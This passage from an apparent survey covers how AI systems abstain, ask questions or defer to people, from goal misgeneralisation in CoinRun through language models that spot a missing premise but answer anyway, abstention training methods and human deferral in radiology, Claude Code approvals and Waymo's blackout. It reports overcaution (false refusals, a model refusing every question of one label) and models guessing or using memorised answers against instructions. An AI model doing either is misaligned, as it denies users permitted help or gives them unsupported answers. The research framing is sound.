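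In these tests on small simulated maps, the method avoided lava more reliably than planning that took the reward literally. It was less successful when the designer based the reward on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. Such a classifier can label lava as a target, and the robot then loses the information it needs to be cautious.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. They suggest following up by asking the designer questions. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the system asks for the user's preferences about the states where it is most uncertain.

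### Generating the rival goals

Concept extrapolation starts from the observation that a concept can fail when features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition of death as an example. A stopped heart was once a reliable sign of death, but surgeons can now stop a patient's heart and restart it, so a police robot with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

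Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to the coin problem with a proprietary algorithm called ACE:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right, and collected examples of situations that did and did not earn a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward information.
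3. ACE compared the new images with the old examples and produced two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. A person could look at an image that scored highly under each function and choose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

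A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. The researchers tested their agents on 50,000 other levels with random coins.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that keeps moving or jumping right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| Agent with the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

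The baseline shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. The standard agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding obstacles. The agent with the human choice sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, which is good evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better goal, because this agent, unlike the standard one, also practised on the new kind of level. Extra practice probably explains little of the gap, since the standard agent had already trained for 200 million steps. A fairer control would give the standard agent the same 100,000 extra steps with "go right" as its reward. Other researchers also can't easily check how ACE found the two functions, because it is proprietary.

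The test doesn't show that an agent can recognise the problem the first time it sees a misplaced coin. ACE needed images from 50 new levels, and the agent collected them by exploring. Exploring is harmless in a game, but where one mistake could be fatal, someone would have to collect the data another way.

Countless goals fit any training record, as Goodman's "grue" illustrates. Comparing them on new, unlabelled data narrows the search to goals that differ on situations the system actually meets, much as Rejectron searches for a rule that disagrees with its classifier. This works only if the right goal is among those the search finds.

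Averaging the candidate goals works in CoinRun because an agent can head right and pick up the coin on the way. But if one goal is to prevent stopped hearts and the other is to prevent brain death, the two conflict when a patient needs a heart transplant. The system then needs to ask which one its designers meant.

### When the system learns the wrong rule for asking

Systems that learn to ask for missing information can also misgeneralise. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer asked for the two unknown values in a sum such as x + y − 3 before answering. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked questions such as "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first".

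A model can also learn the wrong rule for when to refuse. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate two characters. One answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and the other did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero because the model refused them all. The questions were identical apart from the label, which means many of the refusals were false abstentions.

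The same pattern appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because the models were deliberately taught both habits, the experiment doesn't show how often the pattern arises in ordinary training. Designers can test for it by changing features that stayed fixed in training, such as a label or the number of unknowns, and checking whether the system still asks and refuses in the right cases.

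## How language models recognise an unanswerable question and still answer it

A language model can have good reason to refuse a question that looks ordinary. The person asking may have left out facts, assumed something false, asked about an event that hasn't happened yet, or set a kind of problem that the model usually gets wrong. These cases call for different responses, and only some take the model beyond its training.

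### Five grounds for not answering

Three of the examples in the table come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). The phone call comes from *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026).

| Ground | Example | What would help | Beyond training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The cost of a 36-minute call, with no price for the first 16 minutes | The missing price | No, the gap is in the question |
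| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Correcting the premise | No, the training data contradict the premise |
| Unknown fact | Who won the 2030 football World Cup? | A newer source, once one exists | Yes |
| Ambiguity | What is the capital of Georgia? | Asking which Georgia | No, the training data support both answers |
| Task beyond the model's skill | A competition problem that the model usually gets wrong | A more capable solver | Often |

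More training could improve a model's skill or supply a fact once somebody knows it, but it could not reveal the cost of the phone call, because the question doesn't give the rate for the first 16 minutes. The rate then drops to 20 cents a minute, so the total is $8.00 if the first minutes cost 25 cents each and $8.80 if they cost 30 cents. Both prices fit the question, much as two hypotheses can both fit the training data.

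A familiarity score is unlikely to detect that a question is missing information, because a school exercise with one number removed still looks like thousands of others. The model has to work out whether the question gives enough information to answer it.

Models abstain correctly on some of these grounds much more often than on others. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. The models abstained correctly on 70% of questions with a false premise and 65% of those with an unknown answer, but on only 28% of those with missing or ambiguous context.

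Access to a search tool raised the models' accuracy on answerable questions from 56% to 69%, but lowered correct abstention from 55% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average. Searching can supply a fact the model doesn't know, but it can't resolve an ambiguity in the question, such as which Georgia the user meant.

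### What AbstentionBench found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers, reduced abstention performance by 24% on average. Performance fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of such training. A carefully written instruction improved abstention, but Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that it did not fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty.

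The benchmark covers missing context, unclear intent, false premises, unknown answers, subjective questions and outdated information. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the benchmark has no category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. It counts abstaining on such a question as a mistake.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat versions from the same six families and found a similar effect. The reasoning versions did worse at abstaining than at answering, while the chat versions on the whole did better at abstaining. The reasoning models wrote at least as much working for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though they had usually identified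 the missing information within the first quarter of that working. By contrast, 83 people who took a small set of the same questions spent about as long on both kinds and recognised the unanswerable ones well above chance.

In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Solvers are given sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then have to translate new ones. The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one missing a randomly chosen example and the other missing the example whose removal should do the most damage. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, they removed the only sentence containing *hoti* ("is"), a word needed for two of the questions.

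The models were told to use only the examples provided and to mark any question they couldn't answer. The deletions led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none of the 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on 2 and Claude on 21. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random and targeted deletions, so they did not correspond to how badly a deletion damaged the puzzle.

The same models often detected the damage when asked about it directly. The researchers showed them the original puzzle with its answers, alongside the version with the targeted deletion, and asked whether the answers could still be worked out. In 46 puzzles, that deletion removed a word needed to answer at least one question. GPT-5.4 classified 23 of these as unsolvable, Claude 28 and Gemini 33. This is easier than spotting the gap unaided, because the models had the original for comparison.

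Some of the altered puzzles may still have been solvable from related word forms in other examples. The puzzles are also public, so the models may have remembered the answers. On 21 puzzles, Gemini judged an altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. Answering from memory may produce a correct answer, but it violates the instruction to use only the examples. These counts describe models from earlier in 2026, and all three companies have since released stronger ones.

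### Why guessing pays

Reasoning training usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing gets an average reward of *p* and saying "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Arora and colleagues credit this point to Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues. Any test that counts only correct answers creates the same incentive.

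Deducting marks for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k*. Answering then earns

p − k(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make a chosen confidence *t* the break-even point, we set k / (1 + k) equal to *t* and solve for *k*:

k = t / (1 − t)

A wrong answer must lose 1 point for a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule with the scores shifted so that abstaining counts as zero.

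The choice of training problems also matters. Normally they all have answers, so a model isn't penalised for filling every gap with a plausible assumption. Throughout training, answering every question earns the same reward as answering only the questions that have an answer, just as going right earned the same reward as getting the coin in CoinRun.

### Noticing a gap and filling it anyway

Li and Gu give the example of a question about how much a man paid for six weeks of physical therapy at $125 an hour. A reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, wrote in its working that the problem did not give the number or length of the sessions, and concluded that there was not enough information. It then wrote that the problem was "likely expecting a numerical answer", assumed one hour a week and answered $750.

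To measure how common this is, they gave 404 unanswerable questions to Qwen3-4B. A second language model, which read only the working, judged that Qwen3-4B had identified the gap in 316 cases. In 135 of those (42.7%), Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer. These cases make up nearly two-thirds of its 214 failures.

The model's internal activity also differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. Li and Gu trained a linear classifier on this activity to tell them apart, and its AUROC averaged 0.957 across the layers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

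Li and Gu's remedy, AbstentionOPSD, trains the model to behave as it already does when someone reminds it that it may abstain. It needs two copies of the model. The teacher never changes and has a two-sentence instruction to answer answerable questions and abstain on the rest. The student has no instruction and learns as follows:

1. The student writes 32 responses to the phone call problem.
2. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the method compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token, given what the student has written so far.
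3. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. It repeats this ten times with the same problem.

The measure of disagreement in step 2 is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If π(v) is the student's probability for token *v* and τ(v) is the teacher's, it is

Σ_v π(v) log [π(v) / τ(v)]

Suppose the student has written that the first price is missing. It gives a 90% probability to a word that begins an assumption and 10% to one that begins an abstention, while the teacher gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 ln 3 + 0.1 ln(1/7), or about 0.79. The divergence is zero where the two agree, so training mostly changes the student's output where it would guess and the teacher would not. Nobody has to supply the correct answer or label the problem as unanswerable.

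The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on the 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable questions. None of these questions came from the same original problem as any training example.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Answerable, answered correctly | Unanswerable, abstained | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
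| Trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 89.1% | 83.4% | 1.2% |
| Trained on the phone call problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Training on one problem beat training on the mixed set because the student and teacher already agreed about most answerable problems, so these taught the student little. The method is impressive for how little data it needed, but its lead on the 672 unanswerable problems was only 0.6 percentage points overall, or about four questions, and it produced more false abstentions.

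Training mainly changed what the model did after noticing a gap. In 356 cases, the trained model pointed out the gap while working through the question, and it gave an unsupported answer in only 16 of them. The linear classifier, which Li and Gu did not retrain, separated the two kinds of question about as well as before. In most of the remaining failures, the model either did not point out the gap while working or did not finish properly.

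#### Was the missing information what mattered?

To test whether any brief training would have the same effect, Li and Gu restored the missing price to the phone call problem and trained on that version. Abstention on unanswerable questions stayed near its original level, at 45.8%. Five invented problems without mathematics, such as asking which option someone chose under an unstated rule, raised it to 76.7% on average. A comparable problem that stated its rule raised it to only 49.8%.

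In one control, training on an ordinary, solvable problem about picking apples raised abstention from 47.0% to 60.9%, which fits their explanation less well. Missing information therefore accounts for most of the gain, but some can come from other sources.

Li and Gu also ranked the unanswerable training problems by how much student and teacher disagreed at the start. The two problems with the least disagreement produced almost no gain, which they attribute to the problems being intricate. But one of the two asks for the largest angle of a triangle in which one angle is twice the smallest and another is three times the smallest. The angles must be 30, 60 and 90 degrees, so the problem is answerable and the teacher had no reason to abstain. Such labelling errors can also distort test scores, because a correct answer then counts as a failure.

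#### Stopping the model from outside

If a model often writes down its doubts, a separate program can detect them without retraining the model. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are more common when models reason about unanswerable problems. Their program calculates the number of these phrases per token at regular intervals and stops the model when the rate is too high.

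One version sets the limit by conformal prediction, calibrated on the highest score the model reaches on each of a set of answerable problems. This caps the chance of halting the model on a new answerable problem, for instance at 5%, if that problem is exchangeable with the others. The guarantee does not cover how often the program catches unanswerable problems, and the program can catch one only if the model's doubt appears in the text.

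### Rewarding a fallback

AbstentionOPSD is designed for gaps that the model can detect in a question. When a problem has an answer but is too hard, the model needs to learn its own limits, which it can do by trying problems. Arora and colleagues train on such attempts, giving a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and *c*, a number between 0 and 1, for a fallback such as "I don't know".

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *c*, an attempt with probability *p* of success scores *p* on average, so the model should attempt the problem only if *p* is above *c*. Setting *c* to 0.8 gives the same threshold as deducting 4 points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for an abstention.

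#### How ordinary training collapses

Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train on rewards, make responses more probable if they earned more than average and less probable if they earned less. Suppose a model tries a hard problem 32 times, with one correct answer, 15 fallbacks and 16 wrong answers, and *c* is 0.4. The average reward is 7/32, or about 0.22. The correct answer earned 0.78 more than average and each fallback earned 0.18 more, but the 15 fallbacks together have a much larger effect.

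The model therefore learns to fall back more often and makes fewer attempts from which it could learn to succeed. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 100%. Once the model nearly always falls back, the gradient does almost nothing to make it try again, even if it could learn to solve the problem.

This happened in a maze where a small network could head for a distant goal or an easily reached safe square. With *c* at 0.3 or above, the network trained with one standard method soon went to the safe square every time. At 0.1 it stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. Adding a bonus for varied actions didn't help.

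#### The log objective

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

where p_S is the probability of success and p_E the probability of error. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, and the second does so as errors become certain. A small change in a rare success therefore has a large effect on the objective.

In practice, the method gives each response a weight. With N_S successes and N_F fallbacks in the sample, a fallback gets c / (N_S + N_F + 1). A success gets the same amount plus (1 − c) / (N_S + 1), and an error gets zero. The method then subtracts the average weight. The 1 in each denominator is a smoothing constant that limits the influence of a single lucky answer. For the 32 responses above, the total effects are:

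| Response | Number | Ordinary policy gradient | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.78 | +0.30 |
| Fallback | 15 | +2.72 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 16 | −3.50 | −0.34 |

The single success now outweighs all the fallbacks combined. But GracefulRL still needs a success among its sampled attempts. In the maze, with *c* at 0.8, it also collapsed into always falling back when it sampled only 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not with 64. The proof that its gradient doesn't vanish applies to the exact average over all possible attempts, not to small samples.

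The log objective also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose a model can choose only whether to attempt a problem, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is below *c*, the average reward is highest when the model never tries, but the log objective is highest when the model tries a share (1 − c) / (1 − q) of the time. With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 10%, the model attempts 22% of problems and gets 20% of all problems wrong. The objective therefore prevents collapse partly by allowing some attempts that lower the average reward. Sampling weakens this effect, because when no attempt in the sample succeeds, the update only moves the model from errors towards fallbacks.

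#### Results in mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with five values of *c*, each paired with an instruction in the prompt. The instruction for *c* = 0 was to be optimistic and always attempt an answer, and for *c* = 0.8 it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." Changing the instruction could then make the same trained model more or less cautious.

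On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from the most optimistic setting's 79.1% to 8.9%, and lowered the share of correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. If the optimistic setting answered every problem, it got 20.9% right, which means the cautious setting got 17.8% right and abstained on about 73%.

This is a large improvement, but the selective risk would still be about 33%. A model that answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right would have a selective risk of at most 20%. The log objective may explain some of the difference because it allows bad bets, and the model may also misjudge its chances.

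At the same error rate, GracefulRL answered more problems correctly than a model that was trained to state its confidence and made to abstain when that confidence fell below a threshold. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned to abstain on every training problem when trained by ordinary policy gradient with *c* at 0.4. When trained with GracefulRL, it ended up answering 21% correctly and abstaining on 58%, so it got about 21% wrong.

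Minesweeper tests the method over a sequence of moves. Revealing a mine is an error, clearing the board is a success, and running out of turns without hitting a mine is a fallback. With *c* at 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model cleared 77.4% of 500 new boards and hit a mine on 6.0%. When trained without a reward for the fallback, it cleared 67.4% and hit a mine on 17.0%, with errors concentrated late in the game, when only a risky move could still lead to a reward. The researchers suggest that safer play also kept the model in positions from which it could clear the board. At *c* = 0.25, the success rate was slightly lower than without the fallback reward, so it's unclear how reliable the gain in successes is.

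### Does shorter reasoning help?

If models find the gap early and then talk themselves out of it, stopping them sooner might improve abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward for this:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the working, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences scores 0.63, while one that stops after 12 scores 0.92. A model could also raise its score by mentioning the gap later, but in the tests *k* stayed about the same or fell.

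They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. They compared this reward with two simpler ones, and the table shows averages over the four models.

| Reward | Accuracy on answerable questions | Working on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | – | 1,261 tokens |
| Accuracy only | down 2 points | 1,170 tokens |
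| Accuracy minus a charge for length | down 9 points | 243 tokens |
| Accuracy minus a charge for continuing past the gap | down 3 points | 591 tokens |

All three rewards improved abstention, including the one that barely shortened the reasoning, so much of the improvement seems to come from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding abstention on them. Stopping soon after finding the gap saves a lot of computation with little loss of accuracy, but a general penalty for length also cuts reasoning the model needs for answerable questions.

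This approach needs correct labels for the questions and a second language model to find sentence *k*. AbstentionOPSD needs neither, and it cut Qwen3-4B's output on unanswerable questions from 4,524 tokens to 2,117.

### When the model abstains too much

Training on one problem made Qwen3-4B answer about 12 fewer of the 340 answerable questions correctly. It abstained on 11 of the 340, so false abstention could account for nearly all of the loss. Li and Gu report that longer training increased false abstention on difficult science questions, where a gap in the model's own knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

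The paper also blames growing caution for a late fall in the smallest model's score, from 80.4% after four updates to 73.1% after ten. But that model's final rate of false abstention was only 0.3%, so caution can't explain much of the fall.

On the AIME test, caution lowered the model's score from 20.9% to 17.8%, a loss of about one in seven of the problems it would otherwise have solved.

A model can score well on some measures of abstention even if it abstains too often. Arora and colleagues tested their mathematics model on AbstentionBench and reported an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size. But 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained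 on every question would score about 0.62 on the whole collection. The 0.677 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model abstained on answerable questions.

Refusing isn't always the most helpful response to a missing premise. In the physical therapy example, the original model's final answer mentioned that the problem left out the sessions and gave $750, assuming one hour a week. The grader marked this as a failure. A patient who does go for an hour a week would find that answer more useful than a bare refusal, though a careless reader might notice only the number. Zhai, Liang and Kang argue in *Abstain-R1* that a reliable model should explain what is missing when it abstains, and they design a reward for doing so. The user can then supply the missing information.

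### Other subjects and larger models

The effect of the phone call problem carried over to other subjects. On unanswerable graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate nearly tripled, to 72.5%, and it also rose on history questions. But these questions, like the phone call problem, were unanswerable because they lacked context, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also became better at rejecting false premises or admitting that it doesn't know a fact. Li and Gu expect that the method won't fix factual errors that the teacher misses and that don't show up in the model's internal activity.

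GracefulRL tests whether abstention learned on hard problems transfers to AbstentionBench's questions, which are unanswerable for reasons other than difficulty. More cautious instructions produced more abstentions on questions that nobody could answer reliably, although the size of the effect varied between datasets.

All these training experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. AbstentionOPSD raised the 8-billion-parameter model's abstention from 47.8% to 85.9%, almost the same gain as for Qwen3-4B. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than giving the instruction alone. These results are mildly encouraging for larger models, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence of how a model many times larger would respond.

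GracefulRL's rewards don't depend on a model's size, and larger models should solve more of a given set of problems, which would make successes easier to sample. The paper doesn't test the method on long tasks such as agentic coding, where designers would also have to define a safe fallback for each kind of work.

AbstentionOPSD specifically requires a teacher that abstains when told to. GPT-5.4 had such an instruction in the linguistics puzzles, but no deletion made it abstain on a puzzle. A teacher copy of GPT-5.4 with the same instruction would have had almost nothing to teach on those puzzles.

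## Deferring to a person's judgement

When a chatbot replies "I don't know", the user has to find the answer elsewhere. If a system instead defers to a person, the case gets decided, but this helps only if the person's judgement on that case is better than the system's by enough to justify the wait.

### Replacing our own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what to do with our own reasoning once someone more reliable has judged a question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's decision replaces the reasons it was based on, which he called pre-emption. For example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator so that the arbitrator will weigh their arguments. If they then weighed the ruling alongside those arguments, the arguments would count twice and the arbitration would settle nothing. Pre-emption applies only to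 a legitimate authority, normally one that people do better by following than by judging for themselves. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to beliefs, arguing that an authority's belief gives us a reason that replaces our other reasons.

Jennifer Lackey treats an expert's opinion as evidence to weigh with everything else we know. Her main objection to pre-emption is that if a trusted authority says something outrageous, we have already set aside the reasons we would use to reject it. Defenders of pre-emption reply that an outrageous claim shows that the speaker is no authority on the subject. But we can only recognise the claim as outrageous if we still use some of our own reasons.

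The main objection to weighing an expert's judgement against your own is that we may do it badly. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70%, that your errors are independent, and that neither answer is more likely beforehand. When you disagree, the expert is right 79% of the time, so you should follow the expert whether you weigh the two answers or simply defer. Weighing and deferring can lead to different choices when you feel unusually sure. If you are right 95% of the time when you feel that sure, your answer has a 68% chance of being right when the expert disagrees, and you should keep it. But if you are right only 70% of the time when you feel that sure, that chance is only 21%.

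Weighing our own judgement against an authority's therefore gives better results than deferring only if our confidence is reliable in the cases where we disagree. A classifier's confidence is often unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which is a good reason to let a competent person's answer replace its own there. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann explain this kind of replacement, called pre-emption, as a form of undercutting. Learning that an authority has judged the matter gives us reason to doubt our own handling of the same evidence, much as hypoxia gives a pilot reason to doubt their own reasoning.

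### When the person is worse

David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced "learning to defer" in 2018. Their approach compares the model with the particular person who would receive the case. If *c* is the cost of asking, the system should defer on an input *x* when

E[person's loss | x] + c < E[model's loss | x]

Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring carries the same loss for every input. The table shows why this rule isn't enough, using invented figures for a program that reads scans, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0.05 for asking a radiologist.

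| Scan | Model is right | Radiologist is right | Expected loss if the model answers | Expected loss if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 93% | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Too faint to show fine detail | 60% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Shows an implant that is rare in the training data | 60% | 92% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Shows a condition the radiologist specialises in | 92% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A system that defers whenever its confidence is below 90% would defer the faint scan, even though the radiologist is less reliable on it than the model. Deferring 100 such scans would add ten errors and waste the radiologist's time. The same system would keep the last scan, although deferring it has a lower expected loss. For the faint scan, the best choice may be to take a clearer scan. If doing so adds a loss of 0.2, it is better than relying on either reader.

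### Training a system to defer

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train the classifier and the decision to defer together. Each training example needs an input, its correct label and the person's own answer. The network has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". If p_y is the softmax probability of the correct label and p_d is that of deferring, the loss is

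−log p_y − [person was right] log p_d

The bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Let *q* be the person's chance of being right on *x*. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network assigns probability P(y | x) / (1 + q) to each label *y* and q / (1 + q) to deferring. "Defer" is then the largest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best label.

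For the scan with the implant, the two labels get 0.31 and 0.21 and deferring gets 0.48, so the system defers. For the faint scan, the figures are 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, so it answers. To include the cost of asking, designers can calculate *q* as p_d / (1 − p_d) and apply the full rule. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick pointed out in 2022 that a trained network can set p_d above one half, which makes *q* greater than 1. They proposed separate yes-or-no outputs that keep the estimate in range.

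Deciding when to defer to a person depends on records of how that person did on similar inputs. One radiologist's record may not reflect another's accuracy, and an unfamiliar kind of scan is likely to be missing from both the training labels and the record. The network then has to extrapolate the person's accuracy as well as the answer.

### How people do on the cases they receive

Medical researchers have tested deferral mostly on past records. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic program and when to defer to clinicians. On mammograms from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the study used opinions that clinicians had already given in their ordinary work, so it can't show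 how they would do if a program sent them only the hard cases.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related arrangement with about 106,000 women. In one group, a program scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read those with the highest risk scores while one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In results from 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the program's group and 5.0 in the other, with 44% fewer readings in the program's group. In the final results, from 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the program's group had a cancer that appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This is strong evidence for using a score to direct human attention, but not for leaving cases to the program, because a radiologist read every mammogram and could see the program's marks.

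How well people judge deferred cases also depends on what they are told. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people judged wildlife camera photographs better when they were told that the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. One likely reason is that a person who sees a doubtful prediction may lean towards it, so their judgement is no longer independent of the system's.

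People can become careless when they receive many approval requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software and can ask its user to approve each command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

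The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the study to argue for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall within sessions. Ordinary users approve 97% of such requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to a question about the overall direction of the work than to repeated questions about single commands.

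A person's accuracy depends partly on how often a system that learns to defer asks for their judgement. Accuracy measured on days when the person had few cases to judge will make frequent deferral look safer than it is.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion.

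Waymo (2026) reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual number. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of those ended with the car driving on by itself.

This figure doesn't show that the requests were unnecessary. Some cars may have driven on only after staff replied, and the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic.

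The waiting caused problems for other people, according to the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. A disabled car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The agency expects that its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency.

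The rule for deferring treats *c* as fixed, but here each request raised *c* for the others. Suppose ten people take 30 seconds per request, and so answer 20 a minute between them. If 15 requests arrive each minute, the waits are short. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. Average demand is a poor guide to how many staff are needed, because a power cut puts hundreds of cars in the same unfamiliar situation at once.

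Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about each car's decision, since asking for help is sensible when it comes quickly. But the cars' software had no way to account for the queue of requests. Designers could give each request a time limit, after which the car takes its best remaining option, such as pulling over before it reaches the junction. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each one separately.

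Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The marker works well for this problem because knowing that the power is out can resolve hundreds of requests. It does not help with other events that affect many cars at once. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

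Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity remote staff have. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars can use or reject the staff's advice, so it serves as evidence rather than as a command that replaces the car's own assessment. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often their staff step in.

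### How often coding agents ask

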